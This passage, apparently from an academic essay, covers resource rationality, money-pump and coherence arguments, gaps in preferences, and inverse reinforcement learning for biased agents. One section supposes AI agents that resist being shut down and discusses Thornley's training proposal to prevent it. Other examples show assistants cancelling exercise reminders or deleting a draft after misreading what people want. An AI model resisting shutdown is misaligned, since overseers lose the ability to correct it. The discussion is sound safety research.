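Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by judging the program from outside. A mail sorter can run the best program without checking that it is the best, because its designer has already worked that out. For people, learning or natural selection could take the designer's place. The effort of finding a good rule is also spread over all the choices the rule applies to, so a deduction of 0.05 for calculation is made up by the fourth choice. This answers the regress well, but it means that the agent itself may represent no objective, and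 that the quality of its rules depends on how well the designer, or evolution, did the job.

A more damaging objection is that a theorist can choose the costs after seeing the behaviour. In the example above, anyone who decides in advance to guess, or to take some odd number of samples, behaves optimally at some cost per sample. Taking two or four is never best, because a tie forces a guess and the person is right no more often overall than with one sample fewer.

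| Cost per sample, as a share of the prize | Best number of samples |
|---|---|
| Above 0.20 | None (guess) |
| 0.042 to 0.20 | One |
| 0.026 to 0.042 | Three |
| Below 0.026 | Five or more |

If theorists can choose costs, strategies and utilities freely enough, resource rationality becomes as empty as the function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does. Its defenders reply that theorists can give up this freedom by measuring the cost of a sample in one task and using it to predict behaviour in another, or by charging people for time, as the anchoring experiments did. The force of the objection therefore depends on how much theorists fixed in advance for each explanation.

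Lastly, resource rationality assumes a utility function rather than discovering one. This matters little in the laboratory, where the experimenter decides what earns money and can assume that participants want it. Outside the laboratory, a theorist who assumes that a job-seeker has some exchange rate between salary and climate can calculate the best way to look for a job, but has no evidence for the exchange rate itself. Lieder and Griffiths treat the assumed function as a hypothesis, which they test against behaviour and revise. That is reasonable, but the same behaviour may also fit a different utility function combined with different cognitive limits. Selten's firm has no exchange rate between profit and market share, so any utility function assigned to it would be wrong.

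### When it is worth calling something an objective

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to treat something as having beliefs and desires. He called doing so the intentional stance, and contrasted it with predicting a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up or its design. A person playing against a chess computer usually can't follow its circuits or its program, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

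Dennett knew that one can treat anything as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In one of his examples, one could describe a lectern as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but anyone could predict that without the description. Attributing a desire is worthwhile only if it allows predictions that would otherwise be difficult or very laborious. This suggests three tests.

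A description of an agent's objective should be shorter than a description of its behaviour. If an agent chooses consistently among 100 options, a single ranking of them gives its choice from each of the 4,950 pairs, so the ranking is shorter than a list of those choices. The function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does is no shorter, because it contains the entire policy. "It wants to destroy blue things" is a short description of Alexander's robot, but so is "it fires when the camera registers blue". The objective has to be shorter than the best available description of the rule, as "it wants to win" is for a chess computer.

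One test of a proposed objective is whether it predicts what the agent does in new situations. The observer should settle on the objective and the description of the options before seeing the agent's choices there. A theorist who splits one option into two only after seeing a surprising choice has failed this test, even if the resulting ranking fits the choices perfectly. The beetles tried to mate with beer bottles, which the hypothesis that they mate with large, brown, shiny things would have predicted and the hypothesis that they maximise fitness would not.

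An agent with an objective should find another way to reach it when something blocks the usual one. In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. Both move straight towards what attracts them when nothing is in the way. The filings stay pressed against a card that covers the magnet, but Romeo climbs a wall or finds another way round it to reach Juliet. A greylag goose behaves like the filings when she continues the motion of rolling an egg after the egg is gone.

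Compensation can also help show what the objective is. If somebody opens a window in winter, a thermostat runs the heating for longer, which suggests that its objective is to keep the room warm. But if somebody puts ice on its sensor, it keeps heating a room that is already too hot. It compensates for changes in the sensor's temperature, and this controls the room's temperature only as long as the two agree. Dennett observed that a simple thermostat could be regulating almost anything, and that adding senses and ways to act rules out more of the possible interpretations.

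An agent can pass these tests to a greater or lesser degree, and may pass them for some objectives and not others. Selten's firm might look for new customers when an old one leaves, and cut its prices when a rival takes part of its market. It would then pass the third test for profit and for market share separately, but it would still have no single objective combining the two, because nothing in its procedure determines how much profit it would give up for a larger market share.

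## Whether the cost of inconsistency forces a single objective

Some economists and AI researchers argue that inconsistency will harm agents like Selten's firm and agents with circular preferences, and that capable agents will therefore end up with a single utility function. Their best-known argument is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with what it started with and less money.

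### Five swaps for five cents

Suppose an agent prefers gamble a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a, as some of Tversky's students did. The agent owns e, and a trader offers it d in exchange for e and one cent. The agent accepts because it prefers d, then pays another cent for each swap from d to c, c to b, b to a, and a to e. It now has the gamble it started with and five cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

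In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses pumps of this kind to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. To predict that real agents will lose money, we must also assume that they pay every time, fail to look ahead, never change their rule, and meet someone able to exploit them.

People with cyclic preferences don't always choose the same way. Tversky's student 1 made each of the five choices in the cycle 75% to 85% of the time. If those choices were independent and a one-cent fee didn't affect them, the student would accept all five offers in a row about 37% of the time. The occasional refusals give the student little protection, because the trader can repeat an offer until the student accepts. Completing the cycle would take about six offers on average instead of five.

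Looking ahead helps more. Suppose the agent knows which five offers are coming and that refusing one ends the trading. It prefers a to c and c to e, but e to b, like the imaginary student who squared the differences in probability. The agent can work backwards from the last offer.

- With a in hand, it would swap for e.
- With b in hand, accepting a would mean ending up with e. It prefers e to b, so it would accept.
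- With c in hand, accepting b would also mean ending up with e. It prefers c to e, so it would refuse.

The agent therefore pays two cents to get from e to c and stops there, with a gamble it prefers to the one it started with.

A trader who expects this can design a different pump. The trader offers a for one cent. If the agent declines, it can have c for free, and if it declines that too, it can choose between a and e for free. The agent knows it would choose e at the last stage. It prefers c to e, so it would take c at the stage before. It prefers a to c, so it pays the cent for a, although it could have had a for free by declining twice.

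The agent could still change its rule. It could stop trading once it noticed that it had paid to get back what it already had, which requires some memory but not a consistent ranking. It could also reverse one of its preferences, but the loss would not determine which one to reverse. Reversing the preference for e over a leaves the ranking a, b, c, d, e, while reversing the preference for a over b leaves b, c, d, e, a. Reversing any of the other three would also break the circle. A successful pump therefore gives the agent a reason to adopt some ranking without favoring any particular one.

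The exploiter is often the least realistic part of the money-pump argument. It has to know the agent's preferences, own the gambles and keep coming back to trade. A jay with circular preferences among raisins loses nothing because of them unless something keeps offering it swaps that require it to give something up.

### Gaps in an agent's preferences

An agent's preferences must be complete as well as free of cycles for a utility function to represent them. Suppose a firm like Selten's prefers one result to another only if it is better on one measure, profit or market share, and no worse on the other measure.

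| Result | Profit level | Market share level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A− | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |

The firm prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. This is a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, because a firm that was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to anything worse than A, including A−.

If the firm chooses arbitrarily whenever it has no preference, it may swap A for B and then B for A−, losing a level of profit without gaining anything in return.

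In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that an agent can prevent such losses with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the firm can't take A− under this policy, so it keeps B. It is no worse off by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

Thornley also argued that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it looks ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. Turning down X could have led only to something worse, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

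Gustafsson's case for completeness relies on the principle that the rationality of a choice does not depend on options that are no longer available. Thornley's policy violates this principle. Under the policy, a firm with B must refuse to swap it for A− if it once had A, but may accept if it never did, even though the available options are the same. Thornley answers that the principle concerns what is rational, whereas the question for AI safety is what advanced systems will do, and a system can follow the policy whether or not it is rational. This is a good answer to the prediction that advanced agents must have complete preferences, but it doesn't show that they will follow such a policy.

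### Theorems, committees and contracts

Thornley also argued more broadly against the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing an option that is worse by its own standards than another available one. He examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none proves it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from axioms about preferences and does not involve losses. The same is true of Leonard Savage's version, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than another policy in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that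 preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness.

Rohin Shah replied that all theorems have assumptions, and gave a simple theorem linking losses to consistency. If an agent puts a price on every possible swap, and no series of swaps can guarantee it a loss, then its preferences are transitive. But pricing every swap requires the agent to be able to compare any two options, and Shah agreed that this assumption, called completeness, was open to doubt. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which results should be called coherence theorems.

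John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had earlier described agents with gaps in their preferences as committees in which every member has a veto. In one of his examples, an agent won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. No ranking of toppings explains both refusals, but a committee does if one member prefers pepperoni and another prefers mushroom. Nobody can money-pump such a committee, because every swap it accepts makes some member better off and none worse off.

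The committee can still miss opportunities, as Thornley objected. Suppose the firm's finance and sales departments can each veto a swap, and the firm starts with A−. It can swap A− for B, and then B for A. Finance vetoes the first swap because B is less profitable than A−, so the firm keeps A−, although A would give it more profit and the same market share.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members can fix this by signing contracts. Suppose John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They have a mushroom pizza, and both would rather have pepperoni. But they can't get there by way of anchovy, because John would veto the swap from mushroom to anchovy and David would veto the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Under a contract, each agrees before any offers arrive to waive his veto if the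 other does the same.

John takes a risk, because the second offer may never come. If he values mushroom exactly halfway between anchovy and pepperoni, he gains on average only if the second offer has more than a 50% chance of coming after they swap to anchovy. But if the firm's departments agreed on the chances of all future offers and signed every contract that benefited both on average, the firm would act as if it exchanged profit for market share at a fixed rate.

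This is the best argument I know of that gaps tend to close.

This argument has two limits. First, the exchange rate would come from the bargain between the departments, so the resulting objective would be new, not one the firm had all along. Second, an agent with gaps in its preferences may not contain members who can bargain. Such an agent could plan to go from mushroom to pepperoni without any contract if it followed Thornley's policy and foresaw both offers.

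Thornley has also proposed building AI agents with gaps in their preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. These agents would have preferences only between outcomes in which they shut down at the same time. An agent that wanted paperclips would prefer more paperclips to fewer by a given shutdown time, but no number of extra paperclips would make it prefer a later shutdown. Indifference between shutdown times would be too fragile for this purpose, because one extra paperclip could make the agent prefer a later shutdown.

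In this proposal, lacking a preference between two options means choosing between them at random. The training therefore gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, without letting it observe or remember its earlier choices. Thornley and his co-authors found in 2025 that this worked for simple agents. More capable agents might fill the gaps in their preferences to protect themselves from money pumps, but Thornley argues that they would not need to, since they could make a plan and stick to it.

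### What inconsistency costs people

If inconsistency does people serious harm, there should be examples. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for them in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016). In 107 articles on money pumps and transitivity, they found no case of anyone being repeatedly exploited through cyclic choices. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of inconsistency making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one new study among them deserved a closer look.

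Preference reversals are easier to exploit. Suppose someone would choose bet A over bet B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell them B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving them $2 poorer. Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on such reversals and related effects, but only four that tested whether people lost money this way.

In those four experiments, people mostly learned fast. In one, reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of exploitation. In another, a group's reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. In a third, the average cost of a reversal fell by 39%, but the number of reversals, which was already low, did not fall.

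There is little evidence that people suffer large losses from inconsistency in everyday life, and fairly good evidence that they correct it when someone makes them pay for it repeatedly. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has looked for losses, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that there are none. They also cite a study of more than 800 people in which those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who didn't.

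In many experiments, people given either a mug or chocolate are reluctant to swap it for the other. This reluctance, called the endowment effect, resembles the pizza committee's refusal to trade in either direction. The economist John List tested for it among professional dealers and ordinary visitors at a sports-card show. He gave each participant one of two collectables at random and offered to swap it for the other. About half should accept if the item they receive doesn't affect which one they prefer. In results published in 2003, nearly half of the dealers swapped, but only about a quarter of the visitors did.

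List reported in 2004 that experienced traders also showed little or no endowment effect with mugs and chocolate, so what they learned by trading cards may carry over to other goods. But people who part with things easily may be more likely to become dealers, so comparing dealers with visitors can't by itself show that trading changed anyone.

### Whether people regard their inconsistencies as mistakes

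People might also become more consistent without losing money, because they want to be. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly students. Participants first decided whether they wanted various rules to make choices for them. The transitivity rule, for example, would choose A over C for anyone who had chosen A over B and B over C. They then chose between lotteries designed to make them break these rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices, and could change either, both or neither.

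Participants adopted the standard rules about 85% of the time, but adopted the opposite rules, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C, only about 10% of the time. Adopting a rule didn't make them any more likely to follow it. When they saw that their lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%.

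Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 66% of violations of transitivity and 78% of violations of menu consistency, but in only 34% of violations of independence, the axiom about mixing lotteries. In an online version with 500 people, participants were as likely to revise their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence itself (31% each).

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data and compared each rule with its opposite. People were clearly more likely to bring their choices into line with the standard rule than with its opposite only for transitivity and menu consistency. In a new online experiment with 451 people, those who had adopted and violated menu consistency corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect is therefore real for menu consistency,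 but may be much smaller than the original figure suggests.

These differences matter because an agent that violates independence can still have a ranking, but it doesn't maximise expected utility. The experiments support the idea that reflection moves some people towards a ranking, but give much less support to the idea that it moves them towards expected utility. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of independence because mixtures of lotteries are hard to think about. People may instead understand the axiom and reject it. Humphrey and Kruse found in 2024 that violations persisted even after participants had read Savage's arguments for the axiom.

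Other evidence is more favourable to the axioms. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed 596 Cornell students the inconsistencies in their choices between imaginary retirement investments and let them reconsider. On average, the students' new choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the main experimental approaches as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching", and people may revise their answers partly because an experimenter has drawn attention to them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules help check for this, because participants faced the same kind of prompt for the axioms and for their opposites.

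### Whether capable agents become more consistent

Inconsistent choices waste resources even when nobody exploits them with a money pump, which is a reason to expect agents to become consistent. Suppose a firm spends £3 million to gain one point of market share in the north, and turns down a chance to gain one point for £1 million in the south. If it had bought the southern point instead, it would have the same total share and £2 million more. A firm that eliminates all such waste will end up paying about the same for an extra point everywhere. Competitors that do this sooner will have more money to spend, and a learning system that gets feedback on its results will also tend to become more consistent.

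Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on the blue-shooting robot, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has long defended coherence arguments, discussed how far training would push an AI system toward a single objective. Alexander asked whether a system rewarded for achievements in the video game Minecraft would single-mindedly pursue the next achievement or develop separate drives for useful things such as food and tools. Yudkowsky expected training to gradually remove any tendency that showed up during training and got in the way of the achievements. He added that a superhuman observer would still see the system doing many strange things instead of the best action.

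Yudkowsky's prediction assumed that the system would be used in the same environment in which it was trained. People who doubt that capability brings a single objective can accept the prediction and point to that condition. Training removes inconsistencies that reduce the reward, but it doesn't select against those that never do. The remaining inconsistencies may cause failures in a new environment, as the jewel beetle's rule did once there were bottles.

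Sceptics can also accept that the firm should stop wasting money. It can stop by comparing the northern and southern offers before choosing, which gives it one exchange rate for this year's decisions. It could use a different rate next year without wasting money within either year. The difference between the rates becomes wasteful only if the firm can move money between the years.

The pressure on an agent to adopt a single objective therefore depends on how many of its decisions compete for the same resources, and on whether it can compare those decisions. A general-purpose agent that divides one budget among many tasks has a lot to gain from trading them off at consistent rates. An agent whose tasks rarely compete loses little by keeping a separate rule for each, however capable it is.

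## Inferring what a rule-follower wants from what it does

An AI system that works for people needs some idea of what they want, whether or not they have a single objective. It can get this by watching what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain their behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply the reward function, and the system learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible.

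### Working backwards from choices

The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. They argued that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than the policy. It can also guide a system in situations nobody has demonstrated. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of. It inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Economists had developed nearly the same mathematics in the 1980s, mainly to predict how people would respond to policies that no government had tried.

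These methods usually assume that people are noisily rational, which is a form of random utility model. The probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / (sum of exp(Q(b)/σ) over all available actions b),

where Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and σ is the amount of noise. If σ is 1, a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time when it is better by one unit, 88% when it is better by two, and 98% when it is better by four. The observer runs the formula backwards, from percentages to differences in Q.

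Even if people did choose this way, their behaviour would not determine their reward function. Suppose a commuter walks to the station every morning to catch a train to work. The observer could assign all the reward to arriving at work, or some of it to the walk. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of each action's probability always fits perfectly as a reward function, but it includes the value of everything that follows in the reward for the action itself. A system using it would therefore still send the commuter to the station on a day with no trains.

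*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential". This is a number attached to each situation that the observer can add to the reward when the agent enters the situation and subtract when it leaves, without changing which action is best. Watching the same agent in two sufficiently different environments can, in principle, resolve this ambiguity. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that doing so determines the reward up to a constant, provided the assumption about noise is true.

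### Maya's exercises

Suppose Maya has back pain and a set of exercises to do each evening. Each session takes 6 units of effort and brings 10 units of relief the next day, for a net benefit of 4 if delay doesn't matter. But Maya weights anything d days away by 1/(1 + d). This is a simple form of hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists use to explain why people may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

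This evening's exercises are worth −6 + 10/2 = −1 to her, so she would rather skip them. Tomorrow evening's are worth −6/2 + 10/3, or about 0.33, so she intends to do those. But by tomorrow evening, their value has fallen to −1 too. With σ equal to 1, she exercises on about 27% of evenings.

An observer who assumes Maya is noisily rational and ignores her discounting will conclude that an exercise session is worth −1 to her, because someone who valued it at 4 would exercise 98% of the time. Watching her for longer only makes the observer more confident in this estimate. An assistant that relied on it to help her might cancel her exercise reminders.

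The observer could do better by checking whether Maya commits to tomorrow's session when she gets the chance. She usually would, while someone who thought the exercises weren't worth doing usually wouldn't. This separates those two explanations but doesn't rule out others. For example, Maya might love her evenings on the sofa and also enjoy signing up for things.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

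Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The planner p takes a reward function and produces a policy, so it includes all of the person's rationality and bias. A planner-reward pair is compatible with a person's policy π if p(R) = π.

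For any policy π and any reward function, some planner outputs π when given that reward function. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π no matter what reward function it receives. An observer who knows nothing about Maya's planner therefore can't exclude any reward function.

An assistant that doesn't know which reward function to serve risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, by which, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as it could have lost in the worst case.

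Most of these planners look absurd, but a preference for simple explanations doesn't remove them, as Armstrong and Mindermann show with three absurd pairs of planner and reward function. The first combines the planner that ignores its input with a reward of 0 for everything. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function much like the trivial utility function, which gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses both parts of the second, so the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and whatever the person does gets −1.

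Another, less obvious description starts with the planner and reward that seem right for a person. It reverses the reward and replaces the planner with one that reverses any reward it is given, then does what the original planner did. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same. All five descriptions fit everything Maya does.

| How Maya plans | What Maya wants |
|---|---|
| Gives too much weight to the present | Less pain and less effort |
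| Does what she does regardless of what she wants | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To do anything except what she does |
| Pursues the opposite of what she wants, with too much weight on the present | More pain and more effort |

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Suppose the shortest program for the sensible pair in the first row is 10,000 characters long. If adding a 50-character instruction to apply the planner to the reward gives a program for Maya's behaviour, the behaviour needs at most 10,050 characters. Adding another 50-character instruction to this program, to ignore the reward, gives the pair in the second row, which needs at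 most 10,100. Similar additions produce the pairs in the third and fourth rows.

The absurd pairs can therefore never be much more complex than the sensible one, and they may be much simpler, because they need only the information in Maya's behaviour. The sensible pair must also specify which parts of that behaviour are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, if an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine, the sensible pair must specify how far each price is from what the item is worth to her.

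Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this second step but do not prove it, and they call it a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If a simple formula could derive such judgements from behaviour, we would expect people to agree more.

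A preference for simplicity can hardly distinguish what Maya wants from its exact opposite, because reversing both the planner and the desire, as in the fifth row, takes only a few characters. This requires no conjecture about how the shortest program for her behaviour works. That program could apply a biased planner to a desire for less pain, particularly if her brain does something similar. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as any other, but simplicity still wouldn't favour it, because the absurd pairs could contain the same program under different labels.

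### What the result assumes

The length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every rival takes millions of characters. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, are short.

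That seems a fair restriction. A language that favours human-like planners would avoid the result, but its designer would have built the answer into it. Simplicity still fails as a criterion if we count running time as well as length, or if we limit the complexity of only one part, since each absurd pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes the pairs in the table's middle rows, but allows mixtures that use one absurd pair in some situations and another elsewhere.

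They also assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. No real observer knows this much, but the assumption makes the result stronger because further observation could not help. Cao's remedy of watching the agent in a second environment fails here, since the policy already covers both environments.

The restriction that the observer sees only behaviour is more questionable. Armstrong and Mindermann's own appendix describes a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win the money, or to lose it to flatter him. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below 50%. Both programs call, but reading the one Alice uses would show which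 outcome she wants. The reader would have to know, though, that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that. A human brain has no labels, so working out what its parts represent is itself a hard problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Behaviour alone can't supply these. For Maya, one such assumption is that people do fairly well by their own standards. This excludes the fourth and fifth rows, in which she constantly defeats herself, but not the second and third, in which she does as well as possible. To exclude those, the observer must also assume something about what people want, such as that they want things like comfort and health, not merely to do whatever they do. To choose between the lazy Maya and the procrastinating one,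 the observer must also decide whether her plans or her evenings better reflect what she wants.

Working out what people want is still possible. People do it all the time and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. But the result means that a learning system won't discover the assumptions for itself just because it is more powerful or has more data. Somebody has to supply them, either directly or through examples of human judgement.

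### Learning the bias along with the reward

Early work on this problem wrote particular biases into the model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) were concerned that a model might predict people's behaviour well but get their values wrong, as with a daily smoker who wishes to quit. Their program considered many combinations of preferences, false beliefs, noise and hyperbolic discounting, and calculated how probable each combination was given what an agent did.

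In one test, an agent walked through a small town three times. It ate at a donut shop twice and once reached a vegetarian cafe by a long route that avoided the donuts. A model without discounting infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the trip to the cafe as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, because the detour looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of seven percentage points.

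Those figures show that the most frequent choice need not be the best guide to a preference. They are only weak evidence that the model's inference was right, because the only standard was the opinion of human judges, who were almost evenly split. The model could also detect only the biases its designers had listed.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works through the night and still misses the deadline. A system that attributed this behavior to hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

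Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They simulated 12 kinds of agent moving through grid mazes with rewards in a few squares, and trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning. Some versions of the method started with tasks whose rewards were known. For other versions, they assumed the agents were close to rational, so they started with a network trained to plan rationally and then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together. The "naive" agent in the table discounts hyperbolically and doesn't foresee that it will give in to temptation, much like Maya.

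| Method | Score, all agents | Score, naive agent | Naive agent's moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Start rational, then learn both | 86.4% | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 71.1% |

Each score is the share of the maximum reward that a system would earn by acting on what it had inferred. Learning both parts from scratch gave the best predictions, even in mazes with the walls moved, but recovered almost none of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead one to expect this. The methods that scored higher did so because they also assumed either that the agents were nearly rational or that the observer already knew what the agents wanted in some tasks.

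The neural networks also approximated exact planning poorly. An exact planner that ignored the bias scored 96.1% for the naive agent, better than any of the learned planners. But when the naive agent's choices were noisy, the exact planner's score fell to 47.7%, while learning from known rewards reached 98.5%. All the agents were simulated and used one planner throughout, whereas a person may well have different biases in different tasks.

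An observer can sometimes infer what people want despite their biases, and the biases can even help. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole near two prizes. A rational person stays away whichever prize they prefer, so their behavior doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist heads for the prize they prefer, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more from them. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that an observer can sometimes use people's yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty to identify exactly how they trade off two kinds of mistake, even if those decisions are suboptimal.

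### The state of the work in 2025 and 2026

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Even a model that fits the behaviour well can yield the wrong reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the noisily rational model can account for any policy that gives every action some chance, but that the resulting reward need not be the agent's own.

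*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different genres of film. In one of its models, the person's average loss from not picking the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best by guessing whatever the person picked last. But no method is guaranteed to learn how good the other options are. Someone who likes thrillers best and always watches them loses nothing, whether comedies are nearly as good or dreadful, so an observer can't tell which is true.

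In the other model, the person's estimates become accurate but the choices stay noisy. The person still watches a comedy now and then, and the observer can work out the values from how often this happens. Because the information comes from the noise, the inference depends on the noise having the assumed form.

Other recent work assumes more realistic limits. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) has robots infer a demonstrator's intention, represented as a short program, by assuming that the demonstrator has limited planning ability. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises earlier methods for setting one level of rationality for a whole scenario, because this discards people's good answers in that scenario along with their biased ones.

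Rust and several colleagues did the opposite with professional tennis players. They treated the reward as known, since a server presumably wants to win the game, and inferred the players' beliefs. They attributed poor choices of serve to mistaken beliefs. This works in tennis because the rules define winning. In their survey, Rawat and Rust found "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents in general, or on telling whether a satisficer can't optimise or has irrational beliefs. The methods have improved, but the results of each still depend partly on an assumption about how people fall short of optimal choice.

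### Economists and the search for true preferences

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. The standard approach treats whatever people choose as better for them, which leads to contradictory advice when their choices depend on how the question is framed.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose relying only on choices that agree with each other. Roughly, x is better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available, however the choice is framed. This relation can't form a cycle. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, the person could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because each option would be ruled out by another.

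Tversky's employer chooses in a cycle, picking x over y, y over z and z over x. Suppose the employer picks x when all three apply. The rule then ranks x above y and y above z, but it gives no verdict on x and z, because the employer has chosen each while the other was available. The rule also gives no verdict on whether exercising is better for Maya, who chooses it a day ahead and rejects it in the evening. It still ranks exercising with music as better for her than exercising without it, if she never chooses to go without music when she could have it.

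This is the most discriminating rule that never overrules a person's choices, and it requires no theory of what lies behind them. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, also by Bernheim, defends it on the grounds that such theories may rest on unverifiable assumptions. But the rule gives no answer in many of the cases where advice would matter most. Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, such as setting aside choices made under a misunderstanding, but somebody then has to decide what counts as a misunderstanding.

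A more ambitious approach treats inconsistencies as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell causes the mistakes, and economists try to work out what the inner agent wants. They argue that economists assume this inner agent is rational without offering any psychology of it.

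Suppose someone in a canteen takes cake or fruit, whichever comes first. If they reasoned correctly, they might ignore the order, but that wouldn't determine which to take. If they have no further preference between the two, an observer who corrects for the mistake has no underlying preference to infer.

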